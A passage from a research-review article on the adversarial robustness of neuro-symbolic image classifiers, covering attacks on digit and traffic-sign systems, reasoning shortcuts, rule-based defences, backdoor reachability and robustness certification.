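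| Path tracing | 0.03 | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

Counting 3s and 4s gives the clearest evidence for symbols, because both versions were about equally accurate before the attack. The accuracy under attack was

plain network: 97.5% × (1 − 0.314) = 66.9%

best hybrid: 98.5% × (1 − 0.071) = 91.5%

For leaves, the plain network did better:

plain network: 86.3% × (1 − 0.600) = 34.5%

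best hybrid: 80.9% × (1 − 0.679) = 26.0%

The largest gap in the table, for adding five digits, mainly reflects the plain network's failure to learn the task. It got only 28.3% of the clean sums right, so the attack could not lower its accuracy much. Richards and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to unbalanced training data. Of the 100,000 combinations of five digits, 6,000 add up to 22 but only one adds up to 45, so the network rarely trains on the extreme sums. The rows for counting and for adding three digits are fairer comparisons.

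Another test supports the result for counting. When Richards and colleagues trained the plain network and the hybrid on a quarter of the data, each counted the 3s and 4s among three digits with 97.8% accuracy. Attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against the plain network and 7.5% of the time against the hybrid, and these rates varied by only about one point between training runs.

The attack reduced the accuracy of both the plain network and the hybrids on photographs to almost zero. Richards and colleagues write that the plain network classified more of the attacked photographs correctly, but the accuracies calculated from their figures are 2.2% for the plain network and between 1.9% and 4.1% for the hybrids.

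Corruptions such as blur and fog gave similar results on the digit tasks. In the five-digit counting task, the plain network lost 27.8% of its accuracy and the hybrids lost about 14%. On photographs and leaves, the plain network and the hybrids lost similar shares. The plain network remained more accurate on corrupted photographs, at about 62% compared with 55% to 58% for the hybrids, because it started out more accurate.

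### Why did symbols help with digits?

The digit tasks have an exact rule that a programmer can write down, so the attacker has to make the hybrid's network misread a digit. If the attack makes the network misread each digit independently with probability p, the attack success rate for a sum of n digits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Solving this for p gives the loss per digit implied by each reported attack success rate. The hybrid in this table keeps the three most probable combinations for each answer. The table omits the plain network that failed to learn five-digit addition.

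| Task and version | Two digits | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, hybrid | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Adding, plain | 4.1% | 6.4% | – |
| Counting, hybrid | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Counting, plain | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.3% |

The hybrid's loss per digit hardly changes as the number of digits grows, as we would expect if misread digits cause all of its errors. The plain network's loss per digit rises steeply, so its learned reasoning layers seem to add a weakness that grows with the number of images. The hybrid loses less when counting than when adding, probably because many misreadings change the sum but not the count.

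The program may not be the only reason the hybrid is harder to attack. The plain network passes 1,024 numbers per image to its reasoning layers, while the hybrid passes only a probability for each digit. A narrower connection might make a network harder to attack even if learned layers still did the adding, but Richards and colleagues did not test such a network.

### Why did they not help elsewhere?

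In the photograph and leaf tasks, the program only looks up a class in a table. A plain image network needs no complicated reasoning for this step, so the program has little reasoning to replace.

The symbols can also be as hard to recognise as the class itself. In the program for photographs, a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws. Photographs rarely show these, so the network probably has to recognise the cat before it can output "retractable claws". A car differs from a ship only in having wheels. Richards and colleagues chose the smallest set of concepts that would separate the ten classes. This often left a single concept to distinguish two classes, so an attacker can change the answer by changing that concept.

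To classify a leaf, the network has to identify its shape, edge and texture correctly, so an attacker can target any of the three symbols. But the evidence that hybrids are at a disadvantage is weaker than it appears from the table, because the collection had only 40 photographs per class and the success rates of attacks on the hybrids differed by almost 11 points with no clear trend.

The speech hybrid has to recognise several sounds to identify one word. Richards and colleagues also trained the two speech versions with different measures of error, so the symbols may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

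Intermediate labels can help outside arithmetic. Richards and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with an intermediate symbolic representation resisted attacks better. In that work, however, a second neural network rather than a program produced the final answer.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Training on the answers alone can't correct a shortcut, because the wrong symbols still produce the right answers.

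Marconato and colleagues give a small example in their later overview. A network learns to read digits from just two sums. Images of a 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. The network could learn the digits correctly, but it could also learn these readings:

| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

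The shortcut gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both training sums are correct. But if the network receives a 4 and a 2, it classifies them as 3 and 4, and the program outputs 7 instead of 6. There are ten ways to divide 9 between the first two images and six ways to divide 5 between the other two, so 60 ways of labeling the four images fit the training data, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

A third example, two images of a 4 with the label 8, would determine what a 4 means, but only if the same network reads each image separately. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on all possible pairs of digits until 30 models of each kind were nearly perfect. Depending on the kind, between 82.9% and 100% learned a shortcut when they could process both images together, and none did when one network read each image separately.

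When the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, DeepProbLog failed to identify the digits even though it read each one separately. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 85.1 for the sums and 0.1 for the digits.

Shortcuts matter most when someone reuses the symbols for another task. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop at the right times. If an ambulance uses the same network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

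Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 for choosing the right actions but only 39.4 for identifying the concepts, which serve as its symbols. Adding concept labels to its training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

Richards and colleagues' counting task also allows shortcuts. A network that reads every 3 as a 4 and every 7 as a 1 still counts the 3s and 4s correctly, so the training answers wouldn't correct it. Yet the counting hybrids resisted attacks well, so a shortcut doesn't necessarily make a classifier easier to attack on the task it was trained for.

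### The shortcut in path tracing

In path tracing, a shortcut and poor robustness did occur together. The program was supposed to follow links between pixels from one dot to another. When Richards and colleagues plotted the network's symbols, they found the links did not follow the lines in the pictures. The network produced the same simple circuit of links for every image and switched a single dot on or off to give the answer, which made its 3,008 possible symbols equivalent to one yes-or-no output.

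An attacker therefore needed to change only that dot. An attack of only ten steps left the hybrids with about 1% to 2% accuracy, compared with 21% for the plain network. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question can fall far below random guessing because an attacker who can switch the answer can make it wrong nearly every time.

The shortcut explains why the symbols gave no protection, but it doesn't fully explain why the hybrids did worse than the plain network, because the plain network also only had to produce a yes or a no. Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to the extra vulnerability, but they had no path-tracing hybrid with correct symbols for comparison. The speech hybrids were also much easier to attack than their plain counterpart, and the study reports no shortcut in them.

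The hybrid did have one advantage, which was that Richards and colleagues could find the problem by looking at the dots and links. An ordinary test would have missed it, because the hybrid's accuracy on clean images was normal. Such inspection may not help against a deliberate attacker. Corallo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit shortcuts to keep the answers consistent with the rules while corrupting the reasoning behind them.

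### Attacking the digit reader directly

Richards and colleagues' attack calculated slopes through the whole hybrid, including the Scallop program. They report no attack that works without slopes, such as trial-and-error search. Misleading slopes could therefore explain some of the hybrids' advantage on digits, as they did for thermometer encoding. An attacker could avoid the program by trying only to make the network misread the digits.

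In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) used such an attack on systems that add three or five digits. In their starting system, NPC, a neural network gives probabilities for each digit. A second component has learned how likely each sum is for each combination of digits, and NPC weights every combination by the network's digit probabilities.

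NPC's reasoning stage, like other exact calculations with soft symbols, provably can't magnify a change in the digit probabilities. This fits the nearly constant loss per digit in Richards and colleagues' hybrids, but it gives no protection if an attacker can easily change those probabilities.

On clean images, NPC added five digits correctly 99.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell below 40% when the attacker aimed at one digit and could change each pixel by up to 0.11. Chen and Zhao's result shows that a hybrid with almost perfect accuracy on clean images can still fail when larger pixel changes are allowed. It doesn't contradict the advantage over plain networks at 0.03, the limit Richards and colleagues used, because Chen and Zhao's limit was almost four times as large and the two studies used different networks.

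Chen and Zhao also built a more robust version, RNPC, whose accuracy stayed above 80% under the same attack. RNPC treats an unfamiliar combination of digits as a damaged copy of a familiar one. Suppose the only familiar combinations are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). If an attack turns the first into (8, 0, 0), RNPC can still assign it to (0, 0, 0), because the two differ in only one place.

The number of wrong digits it can tolerate depends on d, the smallest number of places in which two permitted combinations with different sums differ:

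tolerated errors = (d − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

Chen and Zhao restricted their five-digit task so that d was 5, which lets RNPC tolerate two wrong digits. Ordinary addition permits every combination, and changing one digit changes the sum, so d is 1 and RNPC can't tolerate any wrong digits. Its result of more than 80% therefore does not apply to the unrestricted sums that Richards and colleagues tested.

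RNPC's lead also tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than RNPC could tolerate. On traffic signs, targeting a single symbol damaged several. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the collection was white, so the network may have used the shape to judge the colour, and an attack on one would then also change the other. Training the network on attacked images reduced this effect and made both NPC and RNPC more robust.

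### Concept bottleneck models

Chen and Zhao compared their systems with concept bottleneck models, which also predict named concepts before they choose a class. For a bird, the concepts might include "curved beak" and "striped wing". These models usually choose the class with a learned layer that weights each concept, rather than with a fixed rule. On the digit tasks and a set of altered face photographs, they were less accurate than NPC and RNPC at every attack budget. Chen and Zhao suggest that the learned final step may be one reason.

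*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks that alter an image so that a concept-based model misses a concept, detects a false one, or both, while its predicted class stays the same. A test that checks only the class would count these attacks as unsuccessful. But a doctor who relies on the listed concepts would get a false explanation, and a planner that uses them would start from false facts.

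Training with concept labels gives some protection. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that this stricter training prevents a kind of manipulation that works on prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. The paper adds that attackers might instead target the automatic tools some developers use to create and label concepts.

Reports of very strong defences need checking. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates how far an attacker must move a bird classifier's concept values to change its answer. It reports that a new training method raises this distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200, with a loss of at most 2.2% in accuracy. But the model has 312 concepts with values between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than √312 (about 17.7) apart. If the classifier still distinguishes between species, changing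 its answer can't require a distance of 4,200. The calculation also changes the concept values directly, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would have to alter the photograph.

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether concept bottlenecks make a classifier more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that the studies measured different things. One checked whether the final class changed and found a gain in robustness, while another tested the concepts and found them easy to disturb.

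Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of change using an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They could change the picture gradually by varying those numbers slightly, or switch named concepts on and off before the generator produced it. They then gave the same pictures to an ordinary classifier and a concept bottleneck model built on the same kind of image network.

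When pictures of birds were changed at random, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the plain network at every strength tested, but only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically significant. On an easier collection with ten classes, both models almost always kept their answers. When an attack program searched for the most harmful changes to the bird pictures, the bottleneck model was more robust than the plain network to changes in the generator's numbers but less robust to switched concepts.

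These tests used generated pictures and did not attack individual pixels, so they can't confirm or overturn the results for digits. Switching concepts may also change the correct answer, in which case a classifier may be right to change its answer too. The bird generator used only 15 concepts, and a picture with five of them reversed may show a different species.

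## When can logical rules catch a wrong symbol?

The hybrid classifiers above use rules to calculate an answer from the symbols. Rules can also check the symbols against one another. A stop sign is red and octagonal, so if an attack changes only the label to "keep right", the label contradicts the colour and shape. If the attack also changes the colour and shape to match the new label, the rules find no contradiction.

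A spelling checker depends on the same kind of redundancy. It catches "tomsto" because most strings of letters are not words, but it misses "form" typed for "from".

### Three detectors and one rule

Suppose a car meets only two kinds of sign: stop signs, which are red octagons, and keep-right signs, which are blue circles. Three detectors output the label, the colour and the shape. They can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but the rule permits only (Stop, red, octagon) and (Keep right, blue, circle). If the output breaks the rule, the program chooses the permitted combination that differs from it in the fewest places. For a picture of a stop sign, the results are:

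| Wrong symbols | Possible cases | Detected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two wrong symbols, the program detects a contradiction but still outputs Keep right, because the outputs of two of the three detectors support it. The system can therefore detect up to two wrong symbols, but it can output the correct answer only if no more than one is wrong.

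Most real rules exclude fewer combinations. Suppose the rule is only "if it is a stop sign, it is red and octagonal", and other signs may have any colour and shape. Five of the eight combinations are now legal. For the same stop sign, the program detects two of the three single errors and one of the three double errors. It misses the most dangerous single error, in which the label changes to "not a stop sign", because the rule allows other signs to be red octagons. To catch that error, the program would need the reverse rule, "if it is a red octagon, it is a stop sign".

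If all eight combinations were legal, as all pairs of digits are in addition, the rule would detect nothing.

### Rejecting contradictions

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) uses rules to reject suspicious images. Its introductory example has four labels (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules: every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and everything has at least one label. Only four of the 16 possible label combinations satisfy all the rules.

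The classifier gives each label a score from 0 to 1, so the system turns each rule into a penalty. For "every cat is an animal", it is

penalty = cat score × (1 − animal score)

If an attack on a picture of a motorbike raises the cat score to 0.9 but leaves the animal score at 0.1, the penalty is 0.81. If it raises both scores to 0.9, the penalty is only 0.09. The system rejects an image when its weighted total of penalties passes a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to let the system reject about 10% of ordinary validation images, which is a considerable drawback for a system that has to act on every image.

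The protection also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to make a cat look like a motorbike must change all four labels to avoid breaking a rule, but one who wants to hide the cat only has to remove the label "cat", because the rules allow "animal" on its own.

Melacci and colleagues found that the rules helped most when the attacker did not know them. An attack that took the rules into account could get past the defence, though it needed a larger change to the input. They do not settle how easily an attacker could work out the rules in practice. It would be easy for traffic signs, since their colours and shapes are public.

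Research on network intrusion and phishing shows how much an attacker's knowledge of the rules can matter. The rules in this research apply to the input itself. For example, the average packet in a record of network traffic can't be larger than the largest one. Sheatsley (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, reports that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke such rules, and that enforcing the rules raised accuracy by up to 34%. But *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) describes attacks designed to obey the rules, which made models misclassify more than 95% of inputs. Even attacks that controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time.

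### How a rule can spread an error

A program can force contradictory symbols to agree instead of rejecting the contradiction. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) uses a small example to show how this can turn one wrong symbol into two.

Two images show a 1 and a 4. The program knows that both digits are between 1 and 4 and that they add up to 5, so it permits only (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The network is fairly sure of the first digit, with a probability of 0.9 for 1 and 0.1 for 2. The second image is so unclear that all four digits have a probability of about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead at 0.251. The program multiplies the probabilities for each permitted pair:

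(1, 4): 0.9 × 0.251 = 0.226

(2, 3): 0.1 × 0.250 = 0.025

The other two pairs have probability zero. The program divides each result by the sum of the results and chooses (1, 4), which has a probability of about 90%. Without the rule, the network would also have chosen 1 and 4, but with a probability of only about 23%, so the rule made a correct answer more certain.

Now an attack on the first image swaps its probabilities, to 0.1 for 1 and 0.9 for 2:

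(1, 4): 0.1 × 0.251 = 0.025

(2, 3): 0.9 × 0.250 = 0.225

The program now chooses (2, 3), again with a probability of about 90%, and both digits are wrong. Without the rule, it would have output (2, 4), with only the attacked digit wrong. The rule is true and the program applies it correctly, but doing so spreads the error to an image that nobody attacked. It also removes evidence of the error, since (2, 4) breaks the rule and a program could have rejected it.

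The result depends on how clear the second image is. If the network had given that image a probability of 0.95 for 4 and 0.03 for 3, the products after the attack would be 0.095 for (1, 4) and 0.027 for (2, 3), so the rule would have corrected the attacked digit. But a stronger attack could raise the probability of 2 in the first image to 0.99, and the program would choose (2, 3) again. A rule that forces symbols to agree favours the more confident prediction, and an attacker can often make a network very confident in a wrong one.

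Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because an error in any network can spread. He adds that knowing the rules might help an attacker change a chosen symbol indirectly.

### Giving each rule a vote

A less rigid method lets other evidence outweigh each rule. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, KEMLP, built to recognise 12 types of German traffic sign. A main network classifies the whole sign, and 18 other networks check for particular borders and contents, such as arrows and digits.

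KEMLP uses two kinds of rule. A permissive rule names a feature that is enough to identify a sign, such as "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". A preventive rule names a feature that a sign must have, such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon". Together, the rules can catch both missed and false stop signs.

KEMLP applies the rules each time it classifies an image. Every rule has a weight learned in training, and so does the main network's answer. Each possible answer scores the total weight of the rules it satisfies, plus the main network's weight if the network agrees with it. Suppose an attack makes the main network miss a stop sign, while the octagon detectors still work. With invented weights of 2 for the main network, 3 for the permissive rule and 1 for the preventive rule, the scores are

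stop sign: 3 + 1 = 4

not a stop sign: 2 + 1 = 3

The preventive rule supports both answers, because it places no condition on signs that are not stop signs. KEMLP turns the scores into probabilities of e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e³) = 73% for a stop sign and 27% against, so the detectors' evidence outweighs the main network's.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that adding detectors helps under certain conditions. In the simplest case there are *n* rules of each kind. Each detector raises its objection or support when it should with probability α, and when it should not with probability ε. Then

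accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, accuracy is at least 63% with two rules of each kind and at least 95% with six, even if attacks always fool the main network. But the proof assumes the detectors err independently, so it doesn't cover a perturbation that fools several of them at once.

The design of KEMLP makes shared errors less likely. Before most of the detectors process the image, conventional image-processing software cuts out the border or traces the outline of the contents, so those detectors work from different pixels than the main network does.

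The table shows the percentage of signs classified correctly. The adversarially trained network had learned from images attacked with a budget of 16/255.

| Main network | Attack aimed at | Budget | Main network alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No attack | – | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Ordinary | Main network | 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary | Imitation of KEMLP | 8/255 | 60.5 | 76.2 |
| Adversarially trained | No attack | – | 84.5 | 94.7 |
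| Adversarially trained | Main network | 8/255 | 71.9 | 85.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Imitation of KEMLP | 8/255 | 81.5 | 86.4 |
| Adversarially trained | Imitation of KEMLP | 32/255 | 70.1 | 68.4 |

The gains are largest when the attack targets only the main network. Gürel and colleagues could not compute gradients through all of KEMLP because parts of it are ordinary software. To attack the full system, they trained a single network to imitate KEMLP's answers, then tested KEMLP on images that fooled the imitation. KEMLP still helped in most of these tests, though it did slightly worse than the adversarially trained network at the largest attack budget.

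Gürel and colleagues take the results against the imitation as a sign that hidden gradients do not explain all of the gain. That is reasonable, but the attack is indirect, and they did not attack KEMLP itself with approximated slopes, the method that defeated thermometer encoding. KEMLP's most striking result did not come from a direct attack either. On 40 images of stop signs with digitally added stickers, the main network alone recognised 5% and KEMLP 87.5%, but the stickers had been designed to fool a network like the main one, not the octagon detectors.

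The rules may also account for only part of the improvement. All seven baselines were single networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of 18 extra detectors with their own image processing.

### Rules that act only in training

Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026), in *NeuroShield*, use traffic-sign rules in a different way. One network turns the image into 512 numbers. From these, separate output layers predict the sign's class and attributes such as its shape, colour and icon. During training, the network receives a penalty when it is confident of a class but not of the attributes that belong to it. In simplified form, the penalty is

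penalty = −log(combined probability of the attributes ÷ probability of the class)

and it is zero when the attributes are at least as probable as the class. If the network gives Stop a probability of 0.9 but the combined attributes only 0.3, the penalty is −log(0.33), or about 1.1.

After training, the output layer for the class gives the answer, and no rule checks or corrects it. An attacker therefore doesn't need to avoid contradicting the rules. Any protection has to come from how the penalty shaped the network.

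The tests used all 43 classes in a German traffic-sign collection and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The one-step attack changes the image once, in the most harmful direction, and is usually weaker than projected gradient descent.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| Rules only | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
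| One-step attacks | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| One-step attacks and rules | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| Projected gradient descent and rules | 98.5% | 65.8% | 56.0% |

Rules alone made the network less accurate under the stronger attack. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues accept that symbolic logic is not enough by itself, but argue that it improves adversarial training.

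The reported gain of 17.35 points under projected gradient descent is measured against a weak baseline. The network trained with that attack but without rules classified only 4.5% of clean images correctly, yet 38.7% of attacked ones. Attacks should lower accuracy, so something had evidently gone wrong in training. The networks trained on one-step attacks give a fairer comparison. With them, the rules added 18.1 points under the one-step attack and 7.7 points under the stronger one, which is still a useful improvement.

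A network can also reach this level without rules. *NeuroShield* lists a transformer trained without them that scored 59.4% under projected gradient descent, slightly above the best rule-trained network. However, the transformer needed about ten times as many passes through the training data, and it also needed altered copies of the images.

### Backdoors and reachable answers

Corallo and colleagues tested whether a program's rules can block a backdoor by comparing DeepProbLog with plain networks on four tasks. The two systems in each comparison had the same image encoder and training data, and differed only in whether a logic program or a learned layer produced the answer. The researchers used each of four triggers in two ways, to force a particular answer and to cause any error, which gave eight attack settings.

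In the addition and multiplication tasks, the system received an image of one digit and a symbol for a second number from 0 to 9. In the clothing task, it received an image of one item and the name of another. The program permitted only pairs of items that suited the same season and went on different parts of the body. In the driving task, the network identified 21 concepts in a traffic scene, and rules turned them into actions such as Forward and Stop. The attacker could tamper with images and their training labels, but not with the second number, the second item or the program.

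To predict which answers an attacker could force, Corallo and colleagues defined reachability. Suppose that the trigger makes the network read every marked image as the same symbol. The program then combines that symbol with whatever second number or item it has received. The reachability of an answer is

reachability = largest share of test inputs for which any one symbol would produce that answer

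In multiplication, an attacker who wants the answer 0 only has to make the network read the image as 0. The product is then 0 whatever the second number is, so the reachability of 0 is 100%. For the answer 24, making the network read the image as 6 works only when the second number is 4, which happens about one time in ten. No other digit works more often, so the reachability of 24 is about 10%. No two digits multiply to 13, so its reachability is 0%.

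The table shows how often the attacker got the chosen answer with the small-patch trigger:

| Task | Attacker's chosen answer | Reachability | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10% | 81% | 10% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Addition | 0 | 10% | 100% | 8% |
| Clothing | Ankle boot | 57% | 100% | 57% |
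| Driving | Stop | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Driving | Forward and Stop together | 0% | 100% | 0% |

DeepProbLog's results follow reachability closely. When the attacker wanted the answer "bag", the attack never worked if the second item was also a bag, and worked almost every time otherwise. The plain network's lower averages in multiplication seem to come from training runs in which the backdoor failed almost completely.

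In the driving task, every scene in the original data called for the car to take at least one action, but the rules did not require one. About 99% of the time, an attacker could make either system answer that the car should take no action.

Rules gave much less protection when the attacker wanted any wrong answer. With the small patch, the attack on addition succeeded 98% of the time against the plain network and 93% against DeepProbLog. With the trigger that bends the image slightly, it succeeded 56% of the time against the plain network and 86% against DeepProbLog. The false training labels had raised each sum by one. A network can match them by reading each marked digit as one higher, which gives a wrong answer without breaking the rule for addition.

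Multiplication was the exception, with the image-bending trigger succeeding 83% of the time against the plain network and less than 1% against DeepProbLog. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to learn a false mapping that fits the logic. For example, no misreading of a digit in 5 × 8 can change the answer from 40 to 41.

The rules did not stop the network from learning the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal representations, the marked images formed a separate group, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. This group appeared earlier in DeepProbLog than in the plain network. The rules only stopped the false symbol from producing the attacker's answer, so the same encoder could become dangerous if reused with different rules.

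Reachability also depends on which symbols the attacker can't alter. In these arithmetic tasks, the second number was always trustworthy. If both numbers came from images and the attacker could mark both, a sum of 12 would be fully reachable, because the network could classify each image as 6. Corallo and colleagues tested only tasks with one image. They warn that an attacker who could falsify the symbols' labels as well as the final answers might get past the rules with wrong but consistent symbols.

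### Do the symbols fail together?

A rule can compare symbols only if some of them are still right. Take the car that meets only stop signs and keep-right signs, and suppose an attack fools each of its three detectors 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least two detectors are wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the majority vote lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. All three are wrong, and the error goes undetected, only 0.1% of the time. But if the same perturbations always fool all three detectors, the car chooses the wrong sign 10% of the time and never detects a contradiction.

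Real detectors fall between these cases. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that noise aimed at one classifier may affect others, even when they detect unrelated concepts. Chen and Zhao saw this on traffic signs. KEMLP's detectors have separate networks and process different parts of the image, which should make their errors more independent. *NeuroShield* predicts the class, colour and shape from the same 512 numbers, so checking its outputs against one another would probably catch fewer attacks.

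Relations between objects could provide further checks. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes that autonomous vehicles build a scene graph, which lists the objects in view and how they relate. A stop sign in the middle of a lane would then look suspicious even if it were red and octagonal. But the method detects objects and relations jointly, so a single perturbation might alter both.

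The evidence supports using rules as a defence when they exclude the wrong answers an attacker wants and the attacker cannot change all the relevant symbols together. Multiplication with a trusted second number meets both conditions when the attacker wants the answer 13, but the rules of multiplication cannot exclude the answer 0.

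## Can the robustness of a neuro-symbolic system be proved?

Accuracy under attack depends on which attacks the researchers tried. Thermometer encoding looked robust until someone wrote a better attack, and the same could happen to a rule-based defence such as KEMLP. A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no perturbation within a stated limit changes the system's output, so it holds against any attack within that limit, including ones nobody has tried.

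Attacks give an upper limit on a system's robustness, and certificates give a lower limit. If an attack fools a system on 30 of 100 images and a verifier (a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input will fool the system) certifies 50, the system is robust on between 50 and 70 of them. For each of the 20 images that neither method settled, either the attack missed a change that fools the system, or the system is robust and the verifier failed to prove it.

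A certificate for changes of up to 0.001 per pixel doesn't cover changes of 0.002, or fog. Most certificates also apply to only one input, so certifying 1,000 test photographs doesn't guarantee robustness on any other photograph. Researchers have recently looked for broader guarantees. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) checks a sample of inputs and derives a probabilistic guarantee that extends beyond the sample. *Logic gate neural networks are good for verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks built from Boolean logic gates, which make it easier for a logic solver to check robustness globally.

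No certificate of this kind shows that the symbols have their intended meanings, so a verifier could certify a system that relies on a reasoning shortcut.

### Certifying each symbol

The simplest proof for hard symbols treats each one separately. If the margin condition guarantees that no perturbation below 0.01 changes any symbol, the program receives the same symbols and returns the same output. This proof doesn't require analysing the program, so it works even for a complicated planner, as long as the planner is deterministic.

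The test is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose a system counts the 3s and 4s in images of a 7, a 3 and an 8, and a perturbation within the budget might turn the 7 into a 1. The symbol-by-symbol proof fails, although the count would still be one. A finer method lists every digit that each image could become:

first image: 7 or 1

second image: 3

third image: 8 or 0

The program then runs on all four combinations. The count is one each time, which proves that the output is safe. The proof holds even if some of these combinations can't occur, because it then covers more cases than necessary. But this method can require too many runs, since 30 symbols with two possible values each have about a billion combinations.

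### Carrying intervals through the reasoning

When a system uses soft symbols, a perturbation can shift the answer's probability without changing any symbol's most probable value. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on that shift.

One verification method replaces each pixel with an interval. If each pixel can change by up to 0.001, a pixel of brightness 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.499 to 0.501. The verifier then calculates lower and upper limits for every value the network computes, layer by layer. This technique, called interval bound propagation, gives an interval for each symbol's probability. Another standard technique, knowledge compilation, turns the rules into a circuit that contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications. The verifier can therefore treat the network and the rules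 as one calculation and carry the intervals through to the answer.

Take an addition task in which every image shows a 0 or a 1. For one pair of images, suppose the verifier has found these limits:

p = probability that the first image is a 0, between 0.7 and 0.8

q = probability that the second image is a 1, between 0.6 and 0.7

The sum is 1 if the images show 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so

P(sum = 1) = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

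The product p × q lies between 0.42 and 0.56. Since 1 − p lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and 1 − q between 0.3 and 0.4, their product lies between 0.06 and 0.12. Adding the limits gives a probability between 0.48 and 0.68. The lower limit is below 0.5, so the verifier can't certify that the sum is more likely to be 1 than not.

This interval is too wide. To reach 0.48, the calculation uses p = 0.7 in one product and p = 0.8 in the other, although p can have only one value at a time. Using the same p and q in both products gives:

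| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The probability therefore stays between 0.54 and 0.62, so the answer is safe after all. Checking these four cases is enough because the result changes linearly with each probability when the other is fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur when both probabilities are at the ends of their intervals.

Even the range from 0.54 to 0.62 may be wider than necessary, because it is based on the assumption that an attacker can push p and q to any combination of their limits. If both depend on the same camera image, there may be no single perturbation that produces the worst case for both. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes a way to track the dependence between a network's outputs along with bounds on their probabilities, but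 leaves the implementation to future work.

Loose intervals can make the verifier fail to certify an input that is robust, but they never make it certify one that isn't.

### Why exact limits are hard to calculate

Checking the extremes of two probabilities took four cases. Five images of digits have 50 probabilities, which could require 2⁵⁰ cases, more than a quadrillion. The published version of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) proves that a decision version of the problem is NP^PP-complete.

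A decision version is a yes-or-no question, in this case roughly whether some allowed combination of symbol probabilities pushes the answer's probability below a given value. In an ordinary NP problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one is hard. Here even the check can be hard, because calculating the answer's probability from the rules may mean adding up an enormous number of cases. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any other with this structure, so a method that is exact and fast in every case almost certainly doesn't exist.

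Compiling the rules into a circuit does the adding-up in advance. This may take a long time, but the system has to do it only once for all images. Compiling still leaves the search through the extremes, but interval propagation avoids that search by accepting looser limits.

### Certified digits and driving scenes

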